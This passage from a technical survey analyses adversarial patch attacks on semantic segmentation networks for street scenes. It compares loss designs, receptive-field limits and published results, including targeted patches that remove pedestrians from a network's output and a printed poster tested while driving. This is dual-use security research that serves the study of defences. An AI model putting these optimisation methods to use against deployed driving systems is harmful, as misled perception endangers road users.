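| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 0.25/255 | 95.3% | 22.1% | 7.2% |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 0.5/255 | 95.3% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 1/255 | 95.3% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

On UPerNet, the choice of loss makes little difference at 4/255 but a large one at 12/255. The derivation predicts a pattern like this, since already-wrong pixels can't dominate the gradient until there are enough of them. However, the difference at 4/255 may also be small because a better loss could lower accuracy very little further. Even when Matyasko and colleagues combined several versions of their loss, accuracy only fell to 88.6%.

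In the bottom two rows, doubling the permitted change reduced the share of pixels still classified correctly under cross-entropy only from 5.3% to 3.9%, although results with the other loss show that all the remaining pixels could be flipped. With about 95% of the pixels already wrong, the weights from the two-class example (0.99 and 0.1) would give the still-correct pixels roughly half a percent of the total weight.

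Part of the imbalance exists before the attack starts. On unattacked images, PSPNet mislabels 4.7% of the pixels in the Cityscapes test, and a UPerNet trained to resist attacks mislabels 29.5% on ADE20K, a harder collection of scenes. Gu and colleagues argue that small perturbations rarely correct these natural errors, so the attack's first step is more effective if it ignores them.

Ignoring already-wrong pixels altogether can also weaken an attack. Gu and colleagues warn that if the loss leaves them out, some become correct again after a few steps. In the UPerNet test at 4/255, a masked loss, which counts only still-correct pixels, left accuracy at 89.2%, slightly worse for the attacker than plain cross-entropy. At 12/255, the masked loss reduced accuracy to 31.5%, compared with 53.1% for cross-entropy. Already-wrong pixels apparently need some weight to stay wrong, but cross-entropy gives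 them much more than that when there are many of them.

### The diagnosis for patches

Nesti and colleagues identified this problem for patches before most of these tests. They split the cross-entropy into one sum over the still-correct pixels and another over the already-wrong ones. They report that in preliminary tests the sum over already-wrong pixels "obscured" the contribution of the still-correct ones, so their loss treats the two sums separately.

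Nesti and colleagues do not report how large either term was, how many pixels the patch had already changed, or which networks showed the problem, so this is an observation rather than a measurement. A proper check would record the norm of each group's gradient at every step of a patch optimisation. The supplement to their paper reports a related difficulty: the adversarial loss grew so much during optimisation that it masked the term meant to keep the patch smooth, and they had to normalise the two gradients separately. This is consistent with the diagnosis but only weak evidence for it, because cross-entropy rises in any attack that works.

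Later comparisons don't support the claim by Nesti and colleagues that pixel-wise cross-entropy works well for faint perturbations of the whole image, which would make the problem specific to patches. Cross-entropy does enough damage to defeat an ordinary network, as the PSPNet results show, but other losses do more with the same number of steps. The derivative p(k) − δ_yk has the same form whichever input pixels the attacker controls.

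A patch may still be more affected by the imbalance than a strong whole-image perturbation, which can eventually mislabel almost every pixel and leave few correct ones to neglect. In their tests on simulated and real streets, Nesti and colleagues found that the effect of a patch mostly stayed close to the patch. Misclassified pixels and a much larger number of confidently correct ones are then both present until the end of the run.

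### Output pixels under the patch

A separate error is to count the output pixels that lie underneath the patch. Nakka and Salzmann's *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2019) gives the usual training loss as a sum over every position in the image, and Nesti and colleagues used this all-pixel version as their baseline. The true labels come from the original photograph, so if the patch hides some road and the network labels that area "wall", the loss includes thousands of mistakes about road that is no longer in the picture.

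Mistakes at the pixels the patch covers are easy to produce, because the patch replaces the image content there. They don't help an attacker who wants to change the rest of the scene, but they carry almost full weight. A 200 × 400 patch covers 3.8% of a Cityscapes image. If every covered pixel has a true-class probability of 0.01 and every other pixel has 0.9, the covered pixels carry 28% of the total weight. For a 300 × 600 patch, which covers 8.6% of the image, they carry 48%. The Jacobian probably increases these shares, since the covered outputs are closest to the patch.

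Nesti and colleagues removed the covered pixels from the loss. This is simple because the attacker always knows where the patch is, although with random placements the excluded area has to move with it. Leaving out these pixels is correct, but it did not fix the slow progress. They tested cross-entropy with and without the covered pixels, using a 200 × 400 patch against ICNet and expectation over transformation. Both versions were still improving slowly after 200 passes through the training images, or nearly six hours. Their own loss had levelled off after about 25 passes, at a lower mIoU.

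With the patch in a fixed position and no random changes, all the losses levelled off within about 10 passes. Cross-entropy still ended at a higher mIoU than the others, and more passes would not have closed that gap.

In their follow-up work, Rossolini and colleagues describe the weakness of cross-entropy as a difficulty in attacking regions far from the patch. The derivative of the loss does not depend on distance, so two pixels with the same probabilities get the same weight wherever they are. The weighting can therefore explain this difficulty only in combination with the Jacobian.

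## Why do pixels near the patch dominate the gradient?

The gradient depends on distance from the patch through the Jacobian, whose entries ∇zᵢ(k) measure how much output pixel i changes when the patch changes. In a purely convolutional network, these derivatives are exactly zero beyond a certain distance from the patch, and usually very small at much shorter distances.

### The hard limit

How far a patch's influence can spread depends first on the receptive field, which grows with every layer. A layer of width-3 filters widens it by one position on each side. Downsampling, where the network keeps only every second position, makes it grow much faster because every later filter then spans twice the distance.

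If an output pixel's receptive field doesn't overlap the patch, every derivative in ∇zᵢ(k) is zero, so the pixel adds nothing to the update, whatever weight the loss gives it. Kontár and Horváth (2022), in *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, point out that a patch can't change the label of such a pixel.

*PatchGuard* (2020), a defence that relies on small receptive fields, gives a formula for the number of positions in a network's output grid that a patch can touch along one axis:

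w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

Here p is the width of the patch, r is the width of the receptive field, s is the spacing between neighbouring receptive fields, and the brackets mean rounding up. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) trained a per-pixel classifier for street scenes with r = 505 and s = 16 in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. A patch 200 pixels wide could affect 44 of its output positions along one axis. An image as wide as those in Cityscapes would have 128 positions across, so the patch could not affect about two thirds of them.

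### Fading inside the receptive field

Most outputs whose receptive field includes the patch respond to it only weakly. With two layers of width-3 filters, each output depends on five inputs. The middle input reaches the output by three paths, each of its neighbours by two, and each outermost input by one. If all the filter weights are equal, the middle input therefore has three times the influence of an outermost one. With more layers, the difference becomes much larger.

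Luo and colleagues, who worked out the general pattern, measure each input pixel's effect on the output by the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel. They call the part of the receptive field where this effect is non-negligible the effective receptive field. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) instead uses the term for the whole region that can influence an output.

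The derivation starts at the output, with a gradient of 1 at one position and 0 everywhere else. Working backwards through a layer spreads this gradient over the neighbouring positions in proportion to the filter weights. If the weights are positive and add up to 1, each layer acts like one random step to the left, to the right or nowhere. After n layers, the gradient at distance t equals the probability that n such steps add up to t. By the central limit theorem, this distribution approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve, as n grows. For filters of width k with equal weights, its standard deviation is

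σ = √( n(k² − 1) / 12 )

A one-dimensional network with 48 layers of equally weighted width-3 filters has a receptive field 97 positions wide, 48 on each side of the centre. The formula gives σ = √(48 × 2/3), or about 5.7. An input 20 positions from the centre is well inside the receptive field, but its influence is only exp(−20²/(2 × 32)), or about 0.2%, of the central input's. The 23 positions nearest the centre account for about 96% of the total influence. An input at the edge is connected to the output by only one of the 3⁴⁸ (about 8 × 10²²) paths.

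In two dimensions, the effects along the two axes multiply. An input 20 positions to the right and 20 down has about 0.0004% of the central input's influence.

Adding layers widens the effective receptive field more slowly than the full receptive field, because σ grows with √n while the full receptive field grows in proportion to n. Four times as many layers would widen the full receptive field in the example from 97 to 385 positions but raise σ only from 5.7 to 11.3. The effective receptive field would therefore take up a smaller share of the full receptive field.

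These results describe how one output depends on many inputs, whereas an attacker wants to know how one patch affects many outputs. In a convolutional network, the same curve with left and right reversed gives the answer, because every output uses the same filters. Apart from effects at the image border, an output 20 positions to the right of a patch pixel responds to it exactly as strongly as the output in the calculation responds to an input 20 positions to its left.

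A patch contains many pixels, and their effects add up. In the one-dimensional example, an output directly beside a wide patch gets about 46% of its total influence from the patch, while an output 20 positions from the patch's edge gets less than 0.03%.

### What the calculation leaves out

Real filters have both positive and negative weights, so the contributions to the gradient along different paths partly cancel. Luo and colleagues model this with random weights that have a mean of zero, as in a network before training. The gradient then averages to zero at every position, but its variance follows the same Gaussian curve. The typical size of the gradient is the square root of the variance, so it falls off more slowly than the variance does, as the table shows for the 48-layer network.

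| Distance from the centre | Influence, equal weights | Typical influence, random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 68% | 82% |
| 10 | 21% | 46% |
| 15 | 3% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 4% |

The figure of 0.2% at a distance of 20 applies to the simplest case. With random weights, the typical influence at that distance is more than 20 times as large, though still small.

Several other parts of a real network change the curve:

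- **Nonlinearities.** The usual one, ReLU, replaces negative values by zero, which blocks every path through that point. Under some simplifying assumptions, this scales the whole curve by a constant. In experiments, Luo and colleagues found nearly Gaussian shapes with ReLU. Which paths are blocked depends on the image, so the reach of a patch can differ from one picture to another and change as the patch itself changes.
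- **Downsampling and dilation.** A dilated filter leaves gaps between the values it combines and so covers a wider area. When Luo and colleagues replaced three of 15 ordinary layers with either kind, the effective receptive field grew considerably.
- **Skip connections.** These carry values past a layer unchanged. They make the effective receptive field smaller, because a value that skips a layer doesn't spread sideways there.
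- **Global pooling.** Some networks average their features over the entire image and pass the result to every output. This link doesn't weaken with distance, although an average over many positions dilutes each of them.

The mathematical result also assumes many layers with similar weight statistics, and it describes the overall shape of the curve rather than its value at any single point.

Training enlarged the effective receptive field of the street-scene classifier from about 100 pixels across to about 150. A circle of that size covers only 7% of the full receptive field, which is 505 × 505 pixels. Replacing 505 with 150 in the *PatchGuard* formula halves the number of positions per axis that a 200-pixel patch can noticeably affect, from 44 to 22, and so reduces the affected area to a quarter.

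### How early flips feed back into the loss

The Jacobian alone would favour nearby pixels under any loss. Cross-entropy adds to this advantage as the attack proceeds:

1. At first, the network labels most pixels correctly and with confidence, so their weights in the loss are similarly small. Pixels near the patch respond most strongly and largely determine the first updates.
2. These pixels are therefore the first to flip to a wrong label.
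3. As the probability of the true class falls at these pixels, their weight under cross-entropy rises towards its maximum.
4. The next update combines this larger weight with the same strong response, so it serves the nearby pixels again, although their labels are already wrong.

Both factors are small for pixels far from the patch. Their predictions respond weakly to the patch, so they stay confidently correct, which keeps the pixels' weight low.

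For example, suppose three output pixels lie 5, 10 and 15 positions from a single patch value and respond to it as in the equal-weights column above. There are two classes, and each pixel starts with a true-class probability of 0.9. If the attack changes the patch value enough to shift the gap between the two logits by 10 for an output pixel at the patch, the gap shifts by 6.8, 2.1 and 0.3 at the three pixels.

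| Distance | True-class probability, start | Share of gradient, start | True-class probability, later | Weight in the loss, later | Share of gradient, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 74% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 87% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 23% | 0.52 | 0.48 | 13% |
| 15 | 0.90 | 3% | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.5% |

The nearest pixel's share of the gradient has grown, even though that pixel has already flipped and needs no further change. The farthest pixel's share started at 3% because of the Jacobian, and cross-entropy has since reduced it to 0.5%. This feedback is limited, because the weight of a pixel that starts at a probability of 0.9 can grow at most tenfold.

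If the flipped pixel were removed from the loss, the middle pixel would account for about 96% of the gradient and the farthest for only 4%. With a loss that ignores already misclassified pixels, the attack therefore moves outwards from the patch in stages, and the gradient still depends on the Jacobian at every stage.

Like the weighting itself, the imbalance hurts the attack only when nearby and distant pixels require opposite changes to the patch, which they don't in this example. Clipping adds a further limit, because once a colour value has been pushed to 0 or 1 to affect nearby pixels, it can't move any further in that direction to affect distant ones.

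### Where the damage appears

Rossolini and colleagues found that their patches often affected only the area around them. They attacked ICNet, DDRNet and BiSeNet, three fast per-pixel classifiers intended for driving. On Cityscapes, they compared one patch near the centre of the image with two smaller ones in the left and right halves, keeping the total patch area about the same, and scored only the pixels outside the patches. If a patch mainly affects its surroundings, two separate patches should do more damage than one, because more of the image lies close to a patch.

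The table gives the fall in mIoU from the random-patch baseline to the optimised patches.

| Network | One 150 × 300 | Two 106 × 212 | One 200 × 400 | Two 141 × 282 | One 300 × 600 | Two 212 × 424 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| DDRNet | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| BiSeNet | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

ICNet and DDRNet fit this expectation at every size, but BiSeNet does not. With the random baseline subtracted, a single patch was stronger against BiSeNet every time. BiSeNet's self-attention modules can carry information across the image, which may be why a second location did not help the attacker.

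These scores are only indirect evidence, because mIoU doesn't record where the errors are. The main evidence that the errors stay near the patch comes from Rossolini and colleagues' label maps and their outdoor test. For that test, they optimised a patch on 1,000 photographs taken from a car, printed it as a poster 1 metre high and 2 metres wide, and filmed the poster while driving towards it. ICNet mislabelled a sizeable area, but parts of the image far from the poster kept their labels.

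To measure the effect in each frame, they covered the poster with white pixels in a copy of the image and counted how many labels outside the poster differed between the two versions. In most of the earlier frames, less than 15% differed. The effect grew as the car approached, which is consistent with a local effect, but the poster also took up more of the image, so the test doesn't separate distance from size.

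Shekhar and colleagues similarly concluded that their patches against convolutional networks mostly changed labels near the patch, whereas the patch for SegFormer, a transformer, also changed distant regions. They judged this by eye from four images, which showed results for three of their six convolutional networks.

The three missing networks include BiSeNetV2, which the patch damaged most. The patch lowered its mIoU to 0.30, from 0.68 with a random patch. SegFormer's mIoU fell slightly less, from 0.81 to 0.45. A patch covering 1.9% of the image could hardly cause such a drop by disrupting predictions in only a narrow border around itself, so the finding may not apply to every convolutional network tested.

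The clearest figures come from *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*. Nakka and Salzmann optimised a single perturbation for the centre of every Cityscapes image, using cross-entropy over all output pixels. The perturbation changed the existing colours within a limit instead of replacing them. They tried four sizes against FCN, an early convolutional network that classifies each pixel.

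| Share of image perturbed | Share of FCN's labels changed |
|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2% |
| 2.3% | 4% |
| 4.0% | 9% |
| 9.0% | 18% |

The area of changed labels was roughly twice the perturbed area at each size, and the pictures show that the changed labels stayed where the perturbation was.

Local damage can still cover many pixels. Kontár and Horváth placed a patch of just 2 × 2 pixels on the headlight of a parked car and changed the labels of 7,461 pixels in the output of DeepLabV3, a network with dilated filters. That is enough to fill a square about 86 pixels on a side. They optimised the attack for that one image and started from a loss aimed at the car itself, so the result shows how large an area a tiny patch can affect in a favourable case.

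### The missing measurement

None of these experiments measures how much of the patch's gradient comes from output pixels at each distance, and a direct measurement is hard to find. The claim that nearby pixels dominate the gradient is an inference from the chain rule, effective receptive fields and the observed damage.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, come closest to measuring how the gradient changes with distance. They computed the gradient of the output at the centre of the image with respect to every input pixel and averaged it over 1,000 photographs. For a network built on ConvNeXt, which is convolutional, the resulting map shows a relatively small effective receptive field. They publish no values by distance.

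Their formula adds up the derivatives of all the class probabilities, but this total is zero for any network because probabilities always sum to 1. The calculation makes sense only if they used the logits. Even then, it measures how much all the logits rise or fall together, and a common shift has no effect on the softmax or the predicted label. The extent of the picture is probably still a fair guide to the network's reach, but a patch attack follows a different gradient.

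Measuring that gradient would take little extra work. At intervals during the optimisation, one could group the output pixels into rings by distance from the patch and compute the patch gradient from each ring separately. Comparing the results with cross-entropy weights and with equal weights would show how much of the concentration comes from the loss and how much from the Jacobian.

### Loss or network?

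The damage could be local because the network barely transmits the patch's influence to distant pixels, or because the loss gives little weight to those pixels. To a first approximation, the patch can shift a logit by at most the sum of the absolute values in ∇zᵢ(k), because no colour value can change by more than 1. With two classes and a true-class probability of 0.9, the gap between the logits has to shift by 2.2 before the label changes. A loss that gives a distant pixel more weight might succeed if the patch can produce a shift that large there, but no loss will help if it can't.

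The patches of Rossolini and colleagues and Shekhar and colleagues had mostly local effects, even though neither group used plain cross-entropy. Rossolini and colleagues gave the still-correct pixels a separate, adjustable share of the gradient, and Shekhar and colleagues used a masked loss. Already-wrong pixels are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The loss may still contribute, because among the still-correct pixels both losses favour those that respond most strongly.

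A better test would compute the loss only on distant pixels. Nakka and Salzmann ran a version of this test on Cityscapes images reduced to 512 × 1024 pixels. They tried to make the network label vehicles and other moving objects as background by changing only pixels at least a given distance from any such object. Their loss also skipped pixels that already had the desired label with a confidence of at least 0.3, so that pixels fooled early could not dominate it. The table gives the share of attacked pixels that received the desired label for FCN and for PSANet, which uses the same backbone but connects every position in its feature map to every other. The attack stopped once this share reached 90%.

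| Minimum distance (pixels) | FCN | PSANet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 90% |
| 50 | 2% | 71% |
| 100 | 0% | 65% |
| 150 | 0% | 47% |

For FCN, the network seems to be the main obstacle, since the attack failed at 50 pixels even though the loss concentrated on the right pixels. But the changes were faint, and a patch with free choice of colours might work at greater distances. The area the attacker could change also shrank as the minimum distance grew, which explains some of the decline in both columns.

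The targeted attacks by Rossolini and colleagues show that how far a patch's effect reaches can differ between networks, even when the patch is visible. They used two patches, optimised separately for each image, to make the networks label road as pavement. Averaged over 100 attacks, the intersection over union for road fell from 0.97 to 0.00 on DDRNet, but only from 0.96 to 0.81 on ICNet. Road usually covers much of a street photograph, so the patches must have affected pixels well beyond their immediate surroundings on DDRNet. The untargeted attacks had suggested the opposite order, since DDRNet lost less than ICNet at every patch size.

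## Which losses have been designed for patches against per-pixel classifiers?

Attackers have changed the loss for patches in two main ways. Nesti et al. and Shekhar et al. try to mislabel as much of the scene as possible, using losses that give pixels that are still classified correctly more of the gradient than cross-entropy does. *IPatch* (Mirsky, 2021) computes the loss only over a small region away from the patch.

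### A guaranteed share for still-correct pixels

Nesti and colleagues compute each update in four steps.

1. Discard the output pixels under the patch.
2. Sort the remaining pixels into still-correct and already-wrong, according to the network's current labels for the patched image.
3. Add up the cross-entropy in each group and find its gradient with respect to the patch. Divide each of the two gradients by its norm, so that both have length 1.
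4. Add the two gradients, with weight γ on the still-correct group and 1 − γ on the already-wrong group.

If G_c is the gradient from the still-correct pixels and G_w the gradient from the already-wrong ones, the patch follows

∇L = γ · G_c / ‖G_c‖ + (1 − γ) · G_w / ‖G_w‖

The attacker regroups the pixels at every step, so a pixel changes groups when its label changes. Strictly speaking, this is a rule for combining gradients, not a loss function. It provides no single number to track, so the attacker has to judge progress by mIoU or by the share of mislabelled pixels.

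The weight γ can be a constant between 0 and 1. Nesti and colleagues also propose an adaptive version:

γ = still-correct pixels / all pixels outside the patch

A 200 × 400 patch leaves about 2.02 million pixels of a Cityscapes image uncovered. If the network still labels 1.41 million of them correctly, γ is 0.7. This weight starts high, when most labels are still correct, and falls as the attack succeeds. Nesti and colleagues want the patch to cause errors at new pixels first and later to strengthen the errors it has already caused.

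Under the adaptive rule, each group's share of the update equals its share of the pixels, so the average pixel has about the same weight in both groups. Cross-entropy, by contrast, can give a badly mislabelled pixel ten times the weight of a confidently correct one.

Rossolini and colleagues' longer account of the method contains two errors that could mislead anyone reimplementing it. One sentence swaps the names of the two groups, and only the version above fits the reasoning behind the adaptive γ. The untargeted update also has the wrong sign, so it would lower the loss instead of raising it.

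### One update in numbers

Suppose a patch has only two adjustable values, one red and one blue. The still-correct pixels produce the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, and the already-wrong pixels produce (−40, 9), which has length 41. More blue would strengthen the attack on both groups. More red would help to flip the still-correct pixels but would make the already-wrong ones less wrong.

Cross-entropy adds the two gradients. Nesti and colleagues' rule first shrinks them to unit length, giving (0.60, 0.80) and (−0.98, 0.22). The table shows the resulting direction for several values of γ.

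| Rule | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −37 | +13 |
| γ = 0.4 | −0.35 | +0.45 |
| γ = 0.5 | −0.19 | +0.51 |
| γ = 0.7 | +0.13 | +0.63 |
| γ = 1 | +0.60 | +0.80 |

When 70% of the pixels are still correct, the adaptive rule raises the red value, following the gradient from those pixels. If the two gradients kept these directions until only 40% of the pixels were correct, the rule would lower red instead. Blue rises in every row because both gradients raise it, and γ affects the direction of a colour value's change only when the gradients point in opposite directions for that value.

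### The test on ICNet

Nesti and colleagues compared the rule with cross-entropy on ICNet, which they regarded as the most robust of their four networks on Cityscapes. They optimised 200 × 400 patches with Adam for 200 passes over 250 training images. They tried constant γ values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.95 and 1, the adaptive γ, and cross-entropy with and without the pixels under the patch. In the runs with expectation over transformation (EOT), they added noise to the patch, scaled it to between 80% and 120% of its size, and shifted it by up to half its width and height from the centre of the image.

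Every γ tested reached a lower mIoU than either form of cross-entropy, and did so in fewer passes (with EOT, about 25 compared with more than 200). Computing time probably fell by less than a factor of eight, because the rule needs a separate backward pass through the network for each group.

The size of the final advantage is harder to state, because Nesti and colleagues published this comparison as curves, without a table of scores. They report no repeated runs with different random starts, and they used a single learning rate, 0.5. If colour values run from 0 to 1, Adam's first step at that rate moves each value by about half its range, and a smaller rate might have suited cross-entropy better. A gap of 25 passes against more than 200 is unlikely to be chance, but we can't tell from this test how much of it would remain if the attacker tuned each loss separately.

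Nesti and colleagues repeated the comparison on ICNet in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a patch on a virtual billboard. According to their supplement, the new rule beat cross-entropy for "almost all" values of γ. Rossolini and colleagues later wrote that it did so for every tested value in the simulator as well. Under both accounts, the exact choice of γ seems to matter less than giving the two groups separate shares.

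### Is it the normalisation or the reweighting?

A weight of γ = 0.5 treats the two groups alike, yet it also beat cross-entropy. It might seem that the gain comes from normalising the gradients and has little to do with favouring still-correct pixels. The two explanations overlap more than this suggests, because cross-entropy over the same pixels has a γ of its own. Its gradient G_c + G_w points in exactly the same direction as Nesti and colleagues' rule with

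γ = ‖G_c‖ / (‖G_c‖ + ‖G_w‖)

In the red and blue example, cross-entropy gives the still-correct pixels a share of 5/46, or about 11%. Normalising the groups removes the shares set by cross-entropy, and γ sets new ones. Choosing γ = 0.5 therefore raises the still-correct pixels' share to 50%.

For a single image, the only other difference between the two methods is the overall length of the gradient, which is unlikely to explain the result. Adam largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient, and Nesti and colleagues normalised the whole adversarial gradient before adding a small term that keeps the patch smooth. They say they did this in all the experiments in the main paper, which presumably include the runs with cross-entropy.

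Cross-entropy probably gave the still-correct pixels less than half of the gradient for much of the time, because it did worse than all the constants between 0.5 and 1. If its share had stayed in that range for most of the run, it should have performed much like those constants. This is an inference, since Nesti and colleagues do not report the lengths of the two gradients.

Another possible explanation is the balance between images. Read literally, the formulas normalise each image's gradients separately before summing over the images, so each image has a similar influence on the update, whereas under cross-entropy the images with the largest gradients dominate. A control run could test this by normalising each image's total cross-entropy gradient without splitting it into groups. If that run also levelled off after 25 passes, the balance between images would be the explanation.

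### Targeted attacks

Rossolini and colleagues also used the rule for targeted attacks meant to remove pedestrians from the network's output. They found that values of γ below 0.5 worked best, the opposite of the untargeted case, and attributed this to targeted attacks minimising the loss.

A more concrete reason is that a targeted attack defines the groups by the desired label instead of the true one, so a "correct" pixel is one where the attack has already succeeded. A low γ therefore still favours the pixels that the attacker has yet to change. The adaptive γ would be a poor choice here. Most of the image is not pedestrian and has the desired label from the start, so the adaptive rule would put nearly all the weight on pixels that need no change.

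Separate shares help in this case even though targeted cross-entropy already gives more weight to failing pixels. Pedestrians usually cover a small part of a street scene, so the many pixels whose labels should stay the same can outweigh them. A fixed share for the failing group prevents this.

The attack worked much better on single images than across many. With two patches optimised for each image separately, the intersection over union for pedestrians on ICNet fell from 0.48 to 0.19, averaged over 100 attacks. When the same patches had to work on the whole validation set, it fell only from 0.76 to 0.73.

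### Dropping already-wrong pixels altogether

Shekhar and colleagues simplify the method by leaving already-wrong pixels out of the loss. For one image, they maximise

L = (1/|Ω|) Σ −log pᵢ(yᵢ), summing over the pixels i in Ω

where Ω is the set of still-correct pixels outside the patch. They average this masked loss over a batch of six images and take signed steps.

For a single image, this is the same as Nesti and colleagues' rule with γ = 1 if both use signed steps. One method divides the gradient by the number of still-correct pixels and the other divides it by its length, but neither division changes the signs of the gradient's entries.

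The methods differ when a batch contains several images. Suppose one image has 1.8 million still-correct pixels and another has 200,000. Because Shekhar and colleagues average within each image, a pixel in the second image counts nine times as much as an equally confident pixel in the first. This helps the patch cause errors in the last correct pixels of an image. But an image whose remaining pixels are all confidently correct still contributes little, because its average gradient is small. Dividing each image's gradient by its length would give that image as much influence as any other.

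Shekhar and colleagues present the change as a way to reduce the number of settings to tune. It saves little tuning compared with the adaptive-γ version, which sets its own weight, but their loss is simpler to program and needs only one backward pass.

The loss value is a poor guide to the attack's progress. Suppose ten pixels in a two-class problem are still classified correctly, nine with a true-class probability of 0.9 and one with 0.51. Their mean cross-entropy is 0.16. If the patch then causes the pixel at 0.51 to be misclassified, that pixel leaves the set and the mean drops to 0.11, even though the attack has progressed. The loss also has an upper limit, which is 2.94 for the 19 classes of Cityscapes, because a correctly classified pixel must have a true-class probability of at least 1/19.

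### How well does the simpler loss work?

Shekhar and colleagues compared their patches only with random ones, not with patches made using plain cross-entropy or Nesti and colleagues' rule. Their patches lowered mIoU below the random-patch baseline by amounts ranging from 0.04 on ICNet to 0.39 on BiSeNetV2. These results show that a masked loss can produce a working patch, but not whether it is better or worse than the older losses.

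Both groups attacked ICNet with patches of similar area, which invites a comparison.

| Attack on ICNet | Patch | Share of image | mIoU, random patch | mIoU, optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesti and colleagues, with EOT | 150 × 300 | 2.1% | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Shekhar and colleagues | 200 × 200 | 1.9% | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The fall from the baseline is about three times as large in the first row, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the loss. Shekhar and colleagues trained their own copy of ICNet. They ran 30 passes through 2,975 images and scaled each training image to between half and twice its size before pasting in a patch of fixed size. Nesti and colleagues used published weights and a different optimiser, and they varied the patch's size relative to the image much less.

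In the first stage of training, Aggarwal and colleagues keep already misclassified pixels in the loss but give them less weight. Their patch lowers the mIoU of PIDNet-S, a fast convolutional network, to 0.73, compared with 0.78 for Shekhar and colleagues' patch, but they also changed the patch placement, the training networks and several other loss terms.

### Do dropped pixels become correct again?

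Once a masked loss drops a misclassified pixel, that pixel no longer contributes to the gradient. Later updates are computed from the other pixels and may cause the dropped pixel to be classified correctly again. Gu and colleagues raised the same concern for whole-image perturbations.

In an attack on a single image, the loss partly corrects such reversals. A pixel that becomes correct again is included in the loss at the next step, usually with a probability close to the point where its classification changes. In a two-class problem, its weight is then about 0.5, five times that of a pixel at 0.9, so further updates to the patch soon make it incorrect again. Some pixels therefore probably keep switching between correct and incorrect.

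A patch that has to work on many images gets this correction less often. In Shekhar and colleagues' set-up, each image comes up only once in about 500 updates. If a pixel reverts on one image, its gradient doesn't affect the patch again until that image comes back, although similar pixels in other images may push the patch the same way in the meantime.

Misclassified pixels near the decision boundary are the most likely to be classified correctly again when the patch moves or the light changes. This is the best argument for keeping some weight on pixels that are already misclassified, especially in an attack that uses EOT.

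None of these groups counted how many pixels revert, and the indirect evidence is weak. Shekhar and colleagues found that the intersection over union for "road" on PIDNet-L improved slightly after the 15th pass, while most other classes kept getting worse. Road pixels may have recovered their labels, but intersection over union also rises when the network stops labelling other things as road, so the score could have improved without any pixels reverting.

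Nesti and colleagues tested γ = 1, which drops already-wrong pixels as a masked loss does, and it beat cross-entropy. They chose the adaptive γ for their main experiments because it had the best overall effect, which suggests that already-wrong pixels should keep some weight. Its advantage over γ = 1 was probably modest, since they went back to γ = 1 when they studied patch size and resolution in the simulator. An attacker could find out whether already-wrong pixels need weight by counting, at each pass, how many pixels had changed from wrong to right since the last one.

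### Confidently correct pixels still count for little

A masked loss also doesn't change the relative weights of the still-correct pixels, so distant pixels, which mostly stay confidently correct, keep their low weights. Nesti and colleagues' rule has the same limitation, because dividing a group's gradient by its length scales every pixel in the group equally.

In the earlier example of pixels 10 and 15 positions from the patch, the farther of the two supplied only 4% of the gradient after the pixel nearest the patch had flipped and left the loss. It would have supplied 12% if the loss had weighted both equally. Cross-entropy therefore cuts the farther pixel's share to about a third of what equal weights would give, but even with equal weights the Jacobian would keep that share small.

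Normalised or signed steps partly offset the small gradients from distant pixels. Once the nearby pixels have changed class permanently, even a small gradient from distant ones produces a full-sized step. But if nearby pixels stay close to the decision boundary, they keep returning to the loss with a large weight and a strong response to the patch, and their gradients can outweigh those from distant pixels each time.

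This is inferred from the formulas, because no one has yet measured how the gradient varies with distance from the patch. Rossolini and colleagues compared their untargeted loss with cross-entropy using mIoU over the whole scene, so their results can't show whether the new loss affected pixels farther from the patch or did more damage near it.

One could extend the idea by grouping the pixels that are still classified correctly into rings around the patch and normalising each ring's gradient separately. This would guarantee distant pixels a share of the update, but much of the update might then go to pixels that the patch cannot flip.

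### Aiming at a distant region

Mirsky avoids competition from nearby pixels by leaving them out of the loss. The attacker chooses a location and a class k, for example "pavement" in the middle of a road. A mask keeps only the network's probability for class k inside a small region around that location. The loss compares this probability with a target pattern, which is 1 throughout the region if the aim is to insert an object. The pattern can also have a shape, and Mirsky made a network predict "tree" in the shape of a conference logo.

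The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D = Σ t · log(t / p)

where t is the target probability and p the network's. Mirsky also tried cross-entropy, the Dice loss (a measure of overlap common in training per-pixel classifiers) and the absolute and squared differences. Most of these took too long to converge or got stuck. The absolute difference worked best in nearly empty scenes, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence worked best in busy streets. Mirsky suggests that the latter makes it easier for the optimiser to exploit nearby features of the scene.

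That explanation is doubtful for inserted objects, because when t is 1 the formula reduces to −log p(k) at each pixel, which is the targeted cross-entropy. If one loss worked and the other did not, the difference probably came from how the code computed or scaled them. Mirsky gives no figures for the comparison. The mask more convincingly explains the attack's reach. It stops nearby pixels from contributing to the gradient, and targeted cross-entropy gives the most weight to pixels inside the region that have not yet changed.

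A patch that may appear anywhere in many different images is hard to optimise from scratch, so Mirsky first trains it in a narrow range of positions and widens the range by one pixel whenever training converges or a time limit passes. In a test on 70,000 street photographs, the patch had to make the model classify the centre of the image as a tree, wherever the patch was placed. The range grew each time the success rate reached 25% and covered the whole image after an hour. The patch soon overtook one trained on all positions from the start, by a margin of 35%.

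### What IPatch achieved

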